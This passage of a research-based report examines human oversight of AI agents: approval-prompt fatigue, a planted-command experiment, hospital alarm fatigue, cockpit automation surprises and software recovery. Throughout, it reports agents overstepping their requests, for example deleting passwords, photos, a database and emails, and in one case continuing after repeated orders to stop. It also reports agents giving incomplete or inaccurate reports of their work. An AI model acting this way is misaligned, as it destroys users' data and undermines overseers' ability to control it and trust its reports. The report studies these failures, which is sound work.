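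A shared fault does not always produce a queue of requests for help. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three Waymos drove into the same freeway construction zone on 5 November. California then banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The state objected that the cars had entered the zone at all, and faster remote assistance does not help a car that does not request it.

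California also tightened its rules, requiring companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can order a fleet out of an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. The 30-second rule directly addresses the 53-minute phone call, but a company could meet it while its cars still waited for remote assistance.

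### What the companies will not disclose

Markey asked seven companies how often people intervene to help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say. Waymo called the figures trade secrets. It had also withheld figures on the blackout for that reason in January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, it published the number of stops.

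Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo replies that the raw number of requests means little because its software resolves most of them before anyone answers. That is a fair objection to judging driving ability by that number. But working out whether 70 assistants are enough requires knowing how many requests need an answer, how long each one takes, and how high demand rises in an emergency. Without those figures, outsiders have to base the calculation on assumptions.

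### Could software agents fail together?

Software agents can share a cause of failure too. Suppose a company runs 200 agents that use the same database, and somebody changes the password. If ten employees treat each stopped agent as a separate problem and spend five minutes on it, they need 100 minutes to restart them all. If the first employee recognises the common cause, one correction may let every agent continue.

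This is an inference from how such systems work, since the incidents above all involve vehicles and don't show how often software agents fail together. The consequences would also differ, because a paused coding agent does not block an ambulance, and many agents have separate users, so their requests do not all join one queue. But it could be worse for many agents to make the same unnoticed error than for them all to stop. If all 200 agents copied the same wrong figure from a database, nobody would receive a request for help, and someone would have to find and correct 200 pieces of work that looked finished.

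## Why do people stop reading what agents ask them to approve?

A coding agent under manual approval asks before almost every command, including many harmless ones, whereas a robotaxi asks for help when its software is unsure. The agent's prompts let a person stop a mistake before there is anything to repair, but only if the person reads them.

### How often careful reading pays

Suppose a developer gets 200 approval prompts a day and spends 15 seconds reading each one, for a total of 50 minutes a day. If one prompt in 500 is dangerous, the developer will see one about every two and a half days, after 125 minutes of reading. Reading every prompt therefore saves time only if the damage from the average dangerous command would take more than about two hours to repair.

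Some commands would take far longer than that, so careful reading can be worthwhile on average and still feel like a waste. On about two days in three, none of the 200 prompts is dangerous, and a developer who approves them all saves most of an hour without causing any harm. When a dangerous command gets through, the damage may not show until much later, and the developer may never connect it with the approval.

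The base rate, meaning the share of prompts that are dangerous, makes a large difference to this calculation.

| Base rate | How often a dangerous prompt appears | Reading time for each one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | Four times a day | 12.5 minutes |
| 1 in 500 | Every two and a half days | About 2 hours |
| 1 in 5,000 | Every 25 days | About 21 hours |

A safer agent makes careful reading less worthwhile unless it also asks for approval less often. The figures in the table also hold only if the reader catches every dangerous command. If the reader catches half of them, the reading time per catch doubles.

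Figures from OpenAI suggest that dangerous requests are rare in practice. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, the company's coding agent. Of these, 720 would normally have needed a person's approval because they went beyond the restricted area in which the agent may act freely. An automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused seven, or about 1 in 100. This is only a rough guide, because some of the seven may have been harmless and the reviewer may have missed some dangerous requests.

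### What Claude Code users approve

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither post explains how Anthropic counted, so the difference may not be a trend.

Such a high approval rate can't by itself show whether users are reading the prompts. Anthropic thinks it means many users are clicking by reflex, but if nearly all prompts are harmless, someone who read every one perfectly would also approve nearly all of them. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts, which is more than the 1% that OpenAI's automatic reviewer refused on a different product.

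Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude presents for approval. They may reject a safe plan simply because they want a different approach. This gives them a good reason to read plans, since they have a fair chance of finding something to change. The contrast suggests that users care what the agent does and save their attention for requests where it is likely to matter. Plans are also usually easier to understand than commands, which may explain part of the difference.

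Standing permissions are better evidence that people have stopped reading, because they keep the prompts from appearing at all. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any program written in Python or run with Node, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts turned off.

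Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users allowed every command that began with "python". A narrow rule, such as one that lets a code formatter run, is a sensible way to avoid pointless questions. But a rule for all "python" commands allows far more than the commands the user was annoyed to be asked about.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them. Some users had knowingly accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. The reports do not show how often automatic approval leads to trouble, since people have little reason to report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

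### An experiment with a planted command

To find out whether people read prompts, researchers have to show them one they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because the command existed only in the text of the prompt.

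Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. With this many testers, the overall figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points, so any serious doubts are about the study's design.

Anthropic published the result when it announced that an automatic check would replace most prompts by default, and the poor human score helped justify that change. The announcement does not quote the planted commands, so outsiders cannot easily judge how obvious the danger was.

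The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command couldn't damage anything they owned. A developer whose company's database is at risk may look harder. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which often makes people more careful, but having nothing to lose probably mattered more. So 13.6% may be too low for developers working on their own projects.

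Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. The fall may reflect fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains only a small part of the result, because about five in six testers missed the danger early in the session, before they had much chance to get tired. They may have brought the habit of clicking from their ordinary work, not cared what happened in a test environment, or not understood the command.

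### Experiments with more frequent dangers

No independent team appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiment, but two studies have tested similar decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recruited people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Some saw only a short description of the action, and others saw the user's original instructions and a history of what the agent had done.

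| Experiment | Bad requests shown to each person | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, instructions and history | 6 of 12 | 67.5% or 75.8%, depending on layout |

People refused a larger share of bad requests when bad requests were common, as the base-rate explanation predicts, but the experiments also differed in many other ways. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had nothing to do except judge requests, and their sessions lasted only about 20 minutes. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action on average, so they barely studied the prompts, but they had only 18 to review.

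The experiments also defined a bad request differently. In Yan's simulation, 88% of people who had to approve each action individually let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some people probably approved these actions because they wanted them. None of these experiments gave people the same task and varied only the share of dangerous requests, which would be a proper test of the base-rate explanation.

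People also seem to notice little during deliberate attacks. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants realised that their agent was deceiving them.

### Prompts that leave out the danger

Reading an approval prompt carefully does not help if the prompt doesn't show what makes the action dangerous. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who does not know how the agent made the file.

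Short commands can hide just as much. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line.

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the short description approved 55% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%. Adding the user's instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%, and arranging the same facts around the action's consequence reduced it to 24.2%. The last reduction could be due to chance, but the overall drop is large. Much of what looks like carelessness may therefore be a lack of information.

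The extra information also slowed decisions, from a median of 16 seconds with the short description to 33–39 seconds with the fuller versions. At 33 seconds each, the developer's 200 daily prompts would take about 110 minutes, and the developer would have even more reason to skim.

### Alarms in hospitals

Hospital staff had trouble with constant warnings long before coding agents existed. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) is a study of every monitor alarm from 77 intensive-care beds over 31 days. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, close to the 200 prompts in the example. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that warned of abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

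Many of the true alarms did not matter either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Drew and colleagues also describe a patient who died in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

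Estimates of alarm reliability vary widely because researchers count different things. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and another in which 16.9% properly signalled a change in the patient or a fault in a machine. An alarm that correctly detects a slow heartbeat can still be useless if the heartbeat recovers within seconds.

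In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore warnings. One was overload, in which people receive too many warnings to pick out the useful ones. The other was desensitisation, in which a warning loses its effect as people get used to it. The researchers analysed about 1.6 million reminders and drug alerts sent to 112 primary-care clinicians. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

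The results fit overload better. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one, and they accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But their acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. In an earlier study cited by Ancker and colleagues, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Both processes may be real, and how much each matters may depend on the warning.

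Ancker and colleagues could not show that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, because patients with more health problems may trigger more reminders and also leave the clinician with less time. Clinicians also often have good reasons to override alerts, and across studies they override between 49% and 96% of them.

There is probably no single level of reliability below which an alarm stops helping. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not established exactly how the number of alarms affects fatigue. The level must also depend on how long a check takes and how much harm a missed alarm could do. If a nurse needs 15 seconds to check an alarm and 88.8% are false, finding each true one takes a little over two minutes. The developer in the example needs about two hours to find each dangerous prompt, so by this measure approval prompts can be far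 less informative than the hospital alarms that staff notoriously stopped hearing.

The comparison with alarms is imperfect because an approval prompt does not signal that anything is wrong. Also, a nurse who ignores an alarm leaves the patient as they are, but an agent usually waits for an answer, so a busy developer can most easily get rid of a prompt by approving it.

### Fatigue and other causes

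Several different problems, often all called approval fatigue, can lead someone to approve a dangerous action, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Cause | Why the person approves | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Attention has declined after many similar prompts | Fewer repeats, breaks, or a change of reviewer |
| Time pressure | Other work seems more urgent | Time for review, or prompts at a better moment |
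| Over-trust | The person thinks the agent is safer than it is | Experience of the agent's actual mistakes |
| Rational skimming | Most prompts really are not worth reading | A higher share of prompts that matter |
| Uninformative prompts | The text does not show what the action will do | A clear description of the effect |

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and the low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment suggests that some respondents overstated how carefully they read.

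Time pressure came up in the interviews, where one person said that agents lose their speed advantage if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Bad timing can also be a problem in hospitals. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Ancker and colleagues found no link between how many patients clinicians saw in a year and how many alerts they accepted, but a yearly total is a poor measure of how rushed a particular visit is.

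There is good evidence that people also skim selectively. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention if dangerous requests look different from harmless ones, but it fails with a command like "python3 setup.py", which looks the same whether the script is harmless or dangerous.

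Some developers may skip reading the approval prompts because they plan to check the code later. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, which was not a significant difference. But a later code review will not reveal that the agent deleted a file elsewhere or sent a password to an outside service.

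Over-trust is harder to identify. Mitchell and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and complacency, in which people stop checking a system that usually works. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that the problem isn't simply a lack of awareness and that more warnings about past incidents would achieve little, though it doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless.

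Growing trust may also be justified. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed code changes over seven months. They approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

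Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, arguing that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. This argument is weak because good reason to trust an agent is also good reason to inspect its work less, and better code leaves less to comment on. The researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved, so they could not rule out either explanation.

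Fatigue should wear off after a rest, so if testers caught more planted commands after a break, with the same kinds of prompts and the same base rate, that would be strong evidence of fatigue. None of these studies tested this. Anthropic's session data and Ancker and colleagues' results suggest that people pay less attention when they get many prompts, but rational skimming could produce much the same pattern, because people learn that most prompts are harmless.

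The remedies can also conflict. Fuller prompts help people who lack information, but Hossain and colleagues' participants found them considerably more demanding, so 200 a day could make fatigue worse. Fuller prompts are more practical when there are fewer of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a restricted area cut prompts by 84%. In the example, that would leave 32 prompts a day, which would take about 18 minutes to read at 33 seconds each. If all the prompts removed were harmless, the share of dangerous ones would also rise from 1 in 500 to 1 in 80.

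## Why do agent failures take their overseers by surprise?

With fewer approval prompts, the overseer is interrupted less often but also has fewer chances to see what the agent is doing. Airline pilots had a similar problem when computers took over much of the flying. Researchers who studied them found that a system could work exactly as its designers intended and still surprise an experienced crew.

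### Automation surprises in the cockpit

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and the account of automation surprise that Woods and Sarter published with Billings a year earlier. A surprise begins when the crew is mistaken about what the automation is set to do. A pilot may enter the wrong setting, or the system may change mode by itself because of how it interprets a pilot's input or outside conditions.

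For example, a crew may expect the autopilot to level off at a certain altitude when it is in a mode that will not do so. The displays contain clues, but crews generally don't notice the mismatch until the aircraft flies through the altitude, when they may have too little time to prevent something worse. In Woods and Sarter's paraphrase of a typical complaint, "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

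Automation is most likely to surprise its users when it acts without an instruction immediately beforehand and gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next, and its users don't fully understand how it behaves in different situations. Most surprises do no significant harm, but occasionally a minor problem that the crew could have fixed grows into an accident through a series of small misjudgements. Reviewers then find that all the necessary information was available and wonder how anyone missed it. Woods and Sarter attribute such accidents to poor coordination between crew and automation, and warn against blaming either one alone.

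### How the gap opens with software agents

A coding agent usually meets all three conditions. It takes many steps after a single instruction, its user has only a rough idea of how it makes choices, and the user mostly sees a summary at the end. The mismatch between what the user expects and what the agent does can start with the instruction, because people leave out details that seem obvious to them.

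In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle vague requests. They built 69 tasks from the everyday work of running software, such as deleting old versions or restarting a service, and worded each request in 32 ways without changing the system or the correct action. When the request named its target precisely, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When the request could fit several objects ("the old one", for instance), that share fell to 8.6%, and agents changed a wrong object in 75.1% of the runs in which they acted. Agents were about as likely to act when a mistake could affect shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it could not (65.5%).

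When the agents acted, they went beyond the intended target or scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. That is 27% to 46% of all runs, since agents often asked a question or stopped. Neither range is a good estimate for everyday use, because most of the requests were deliberately vague, nobody had to confirm the agents' actions, and the models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison between wordings is more reliable, since only the wording changed. It also helps explain why overseers are surprised, because someone who writes "the old one" knows which one they mean, so the request looks clear to them.

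An agent can close this gap by asking questions. Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38% or 45% of runs, depending on the product it ran in, but DeepSeek-v4 did so in less than 2%. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, the model waits before making consequential decisions and otherwise proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate. This should prevent some large surprises, but a user who never reads the assumptions may still get small ones.

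Even a precise request seldom lists everything the agent must leave alone. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder. The folder contains two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products they tried deleted the passwords.

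Across 500 such scenarios, agents took at least one action outside the request in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% in Claude Code. Experience with a model in one product may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. These rates are probably a little high, because a person who rechecked a sample of 50 runs found that about a quarter of the violations flagged by the automatic scoring were false, all of them in one type of scenario.

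Telling the agent what it may touch seems to help. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, removing the statement of permitted scope raised Claude Code's rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. But when Qu and colleagues also varied other features of the scenarios, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points, so its usual size is uncertain.

Many unrequested changes are too small to attract attention. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, asked agents to fill in missing functions in existing programs. An agent running GPT-5 altered the written description supplied with the function in 50.5% of these tasks. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 2.2%, but in 9.8% it made unneeded changes to the software environment, such as installing packages. An environment change may not appear in the list of edited lines that a developer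 reviews, so the developer may first learn of it when the program works on one computer and fails on another.

Newer models may overstep much less. OpenAI used an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to build a test of whether models exceed their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is one test by the company that makes both models, but the drop is large enough that rates from older models are a poor guide to how current models behave.

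### Hidden steps and incomplete reports

Users may be unable to see that an agent has gone wrong. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure in the interaction between people and AI. Their definition of agents includes many chatbots, and an incident could fall into more than one category. In 261 incidents, the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In 152, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people, and in 38 the user could not tell what the system was doing, had done or would do next.

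One user asked Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, to clean up a computer desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. The loss was the first clear sign of trouble, just as the missed altitude was in the aircraft case.

All 12 kinds of failure occurred both when users took part in every exchange and when agents worked largely alone, so closer involvement doesn't rule out any of them. But agents working largely alone accounted for 54 of the 60 incidents in which people noticed a failure too late to stop its effect, and only 35% of incidents overall. One coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds.

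These counts describe what people reported, which may differ a lot from what usually happens. Reports also tend to leave out what the user could see at the time, so the count of 38 for hidden activity is probably too low.

The agent's final report could show overseers what they missed, but developers often catch agents misreporting their work. Even an accurate report can leave out something important. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) describes two tests in which the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. An omission can be harder to catch than a false claim, because the report contains no statement for the user to check.

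The same models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Someone who upgrades may therefore see less overstepping but get less complete reports, and what they learned about the old model's behavior may mislead them about the new one.

### Checking the work and still missing the fault

Weak feedback would matter less if people could reliably find faults by checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can, using 36 people with at least basic Python skills. Each participant completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the supplied checks caught in two, and had a silent fault that the checks missed in the other two. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

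Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a usable result (39%), though they went beyond the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 cases.

| What the participant did | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied checks | 6 | Missed the fault |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning the given example | 23 | Missed the fault |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the fault | 5 | Missed the fault |
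| Produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 | Missed the fault |
| Recognised the fault but did not repair it properly | 4 | Left it in place |
| Tested for the fault, recognised it and repaired it | 26 | Fixed it |
| Found the fault in another way | 2 | Fixed it |

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or trying a sensible test with a cancelled charge might not have exposed the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero.

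Participants produced the evidence they needed in 35 of the 71 cases, so the paper's conclusion that they never did is too strong. But that evidence was missing in 34 of the 43 failures, so the main difficulty was choosing a test that could reveal the fault, and more of the same checks would not have helped much.

In the first round, participants were almost as confident after failing to fix a silent fault as after fixing one, with average ratings of 4.12 and 4.30 on a five-point scale. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of the failures. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed more, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the fault and 3.49 when they did not. They also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself.

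A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from six people.

Success rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate also depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. One participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. A professional protecting a live system might check more carefully, but would also have far more code to search.

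### Why surprise slows recovery

Someone who discovers a failure late has to reconstruct what happened before repairing it. Suppose an agent makes a wrong assumption at step 5 of a 40-step task. A person who notices after step 6 has to check only one later step, while someone who notices at the end has to check 35 to find which ones relied on the assumption. At a minute per step, that takes more than half an hour before the repair can begin. The person who notices late also starts with a false picture of what the agent has been doing, and may look in the wrong place until they realize the picture is wrong.

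Woods and Sarter describe a further difficulty, the escalation principle. The more trouble there is, the more information people have to gather and share, so automation that is awkward to question or direct creates extra work when people are least able to take it on. Wang and colleagues describe a director of alignment at Meta who saw an agent deleting emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It continued until she reached her computer and shut it down, by which time it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

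Such cases show how recovery can go wrong, but not how much time people lose to reconstruction. Dissanayake and colleagues timed whole tasks, so their figures don't separate diagnosis from repair. Research on other kinds of automation comes closer to measuring this, because it compares how well people take over after a breakdown.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues have since defended its findings in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. DOA stands for degree of automation, and the lumberjack effect is named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. While the automation worked, people generally performed better with more of it (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1). When it broke down and they had to do the task by hand, people who had used more automation generally did worse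 (−0.34). More automation also went with poorer situation awareness (−0.29).

The loss was greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Among experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and it rests on few experiments. But if it holds, it matters for AI agents because they choose actions and carry them out.

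Critics doubt that these results apply to skilled work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of the four tested air traffic controllers and found that more automation did not significantly affect any measure, including performance after a breakdown. Jamieson and Skraaning also report that licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator had better situation awareness with more automation. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) concludes from a simulator study of expert operators that the trade-off is absent from such work.

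Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test of the effect. Their objection is reasonable, at least for the nuclear results in the earlier paper, because more automation did not improve the operators' routine performance. Without that improvement, the experiment could not show what drawbacks come with it.

Users of coding agents fall between the two groups. Many have programmed for years, but few have been trained to supervise an automated system the way nuclear operators are. In the experiments behind the −0.34 figure, the automation stopped working and people had to take over, whereas an agent may get one thing wrong and carry on. The general pattern probably applies to agents, but there is little reason to expect effects of the same size.

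### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

The meta-analysis concerns what happens when automation fails. Mitchell and colleagues make a broader claim, that over months or years "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's point about fading skills to judgement in general. People who delegate, they argue, have fewer occasions to look for evidence, question an answer or work through a problem, and so become less able to catch the agent's mistakes. Newcomers may never acquire these skills.

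Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company treats users' approval as a sign of success, it will count even work that users approved in a hurry as successful. Training on those approvals could produce agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would encourage people to check even less.

The steps in this argument have very different amounts of support.

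| Step | Evidence from AI agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People do less of the work themselves | Direct: users hand over whole tasks | Automation has the same effect in plants and aircraft |
| Their skills and judgement fade | Mostly interviews and personal accounts | Bainbridge's account of plant operators; studies of chatbots and other automation |
| They catch fewer failures as a result | Yu and colleagues found fewer review comments over time, but the agents may have improved | Worse performance after a breakdown in laboratory experiments |
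| Careless approvals train agents that discourage checking | None; Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk | People prefer AI models that flatter them |

Some evidence suggests that skills fade, but it falls far short of showing that a developer who has used agents for a year will miss more faults. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

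Most of this evidence is also about delegation rather than oversight. A developer who hands over all their coding and never looks at the result would also lose practice, probably faster than one who reviews it carefully. The slogan therefore overstates how much overseeing is to blame.

Some results point the other way. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants who often delegated long tasks to AI were neither better nor worse at fixing silent faults than those who rarely did, though with only 36 people the study could have missed a moderate difference. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often than new users, which also fits poorly with a steady decline in attention.

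Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise. This makes the job harder, but people may still be able to learn it, as pilots learned to manage clumsy automation. Woods and Sarter found that crews and airlines developed their own policies and workarounds. One training manager told them, "The most important thing to learn is when to click it off." They found that this expertise was a main reason why so few surprises ended in accidents.

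Agents may be changing too quickly for people to keep up. Airline training managers complained that they didn't have enough time to teach new cockpit systems, and an aircraft's automation changes far less often than a coding agent's model.

Another objection is that oversight will matter less as agents become better at doing what people want. OpenAI's drop from 48% to zero supports this for one kind of overstepping. Mitchell and colleagues answer that agents serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them, and that approvals from inattentive users are a poor way to teach an agent what people want. Better agents would still reduce total harm if failures declined faster than people's ability to catch them. Nobody has measured both rates in the same group of users.

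People may improve or decline depending largely on whether they find out what they missed. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had performed. The share of silent faults participants fixed rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, though practice may explain some of the gain. In ordinary work, a developer who misses a silent fault may not get that feedback for weeks, if ever.

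## Which failures can software repair without a person?

Software can handle some failures without a person by repeating a failed step, testing the result, restoring an old copy, redirecting an agent that has strayed, or blocking an action before it runs. But the failures that software repairs most easily are often quick for people to fix too, so repairing a large share of failures can save a much smaller share of people's time. Suppose an agent fails ten times a week, and eight of the failures take a person 5 minutes each while the other two take 75 minutes each. Software that repairs the eight short ones removes 80% of the failures but saves only 40 of the 190 minutes.

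### Retrying and testing

An agent can retry a failed step without a person's help as long as it gets an error message. If a busy server rejects one request in ten at random, an agent that tries up to three times will fail on only one request in a thousand, and nobody has to notice the error or restart the work. Retrying doesn't help when the error has a lasting cause, such as a wrong file name, and a silent failure never triggers a retry. Retrying can also do harm. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, a second attempt may pay the bill twice.

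Agents sometimes retry without changing anything. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on 354 tasks, with and without sub-agents (extra agents that a main agent starts to do parts of its work). In one run, Claude Code repeatedly relaunched a stalled design job with the same instructions. The replacements received none of the earlier findings, so they read the source code again. After four such attempts, time ran out before the agent had written the required program. A limit on retries stops this repetition, but somebody then has to take over.

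Tests can expose failures that don't otherwise produce an error. The agent runs the tests, reads which ones failed, changes the code and reruns them. When this works, the person doesn't have to notice or repair the failure and has less to check afterwards. But tests miss failures in behavior they don't cover. In another of Li and colleagues' runs, Kimi Code had to rebuild a Python package in JavaScript. It checked the new program's normal output but not its error messages, which it knew it had simplified, and declared the task complete.

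A second model can also review the code. In December 2025, OpenAI described a reviewer model that checks every code change proposed inside the company. OpenAI deliberately let it miss slightly more faults in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a checker that is slow or noisy. This choice is sensible, but it means the reviewer will miss some faults that a stricter one would catch.

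### Rolling back to a checkpoint

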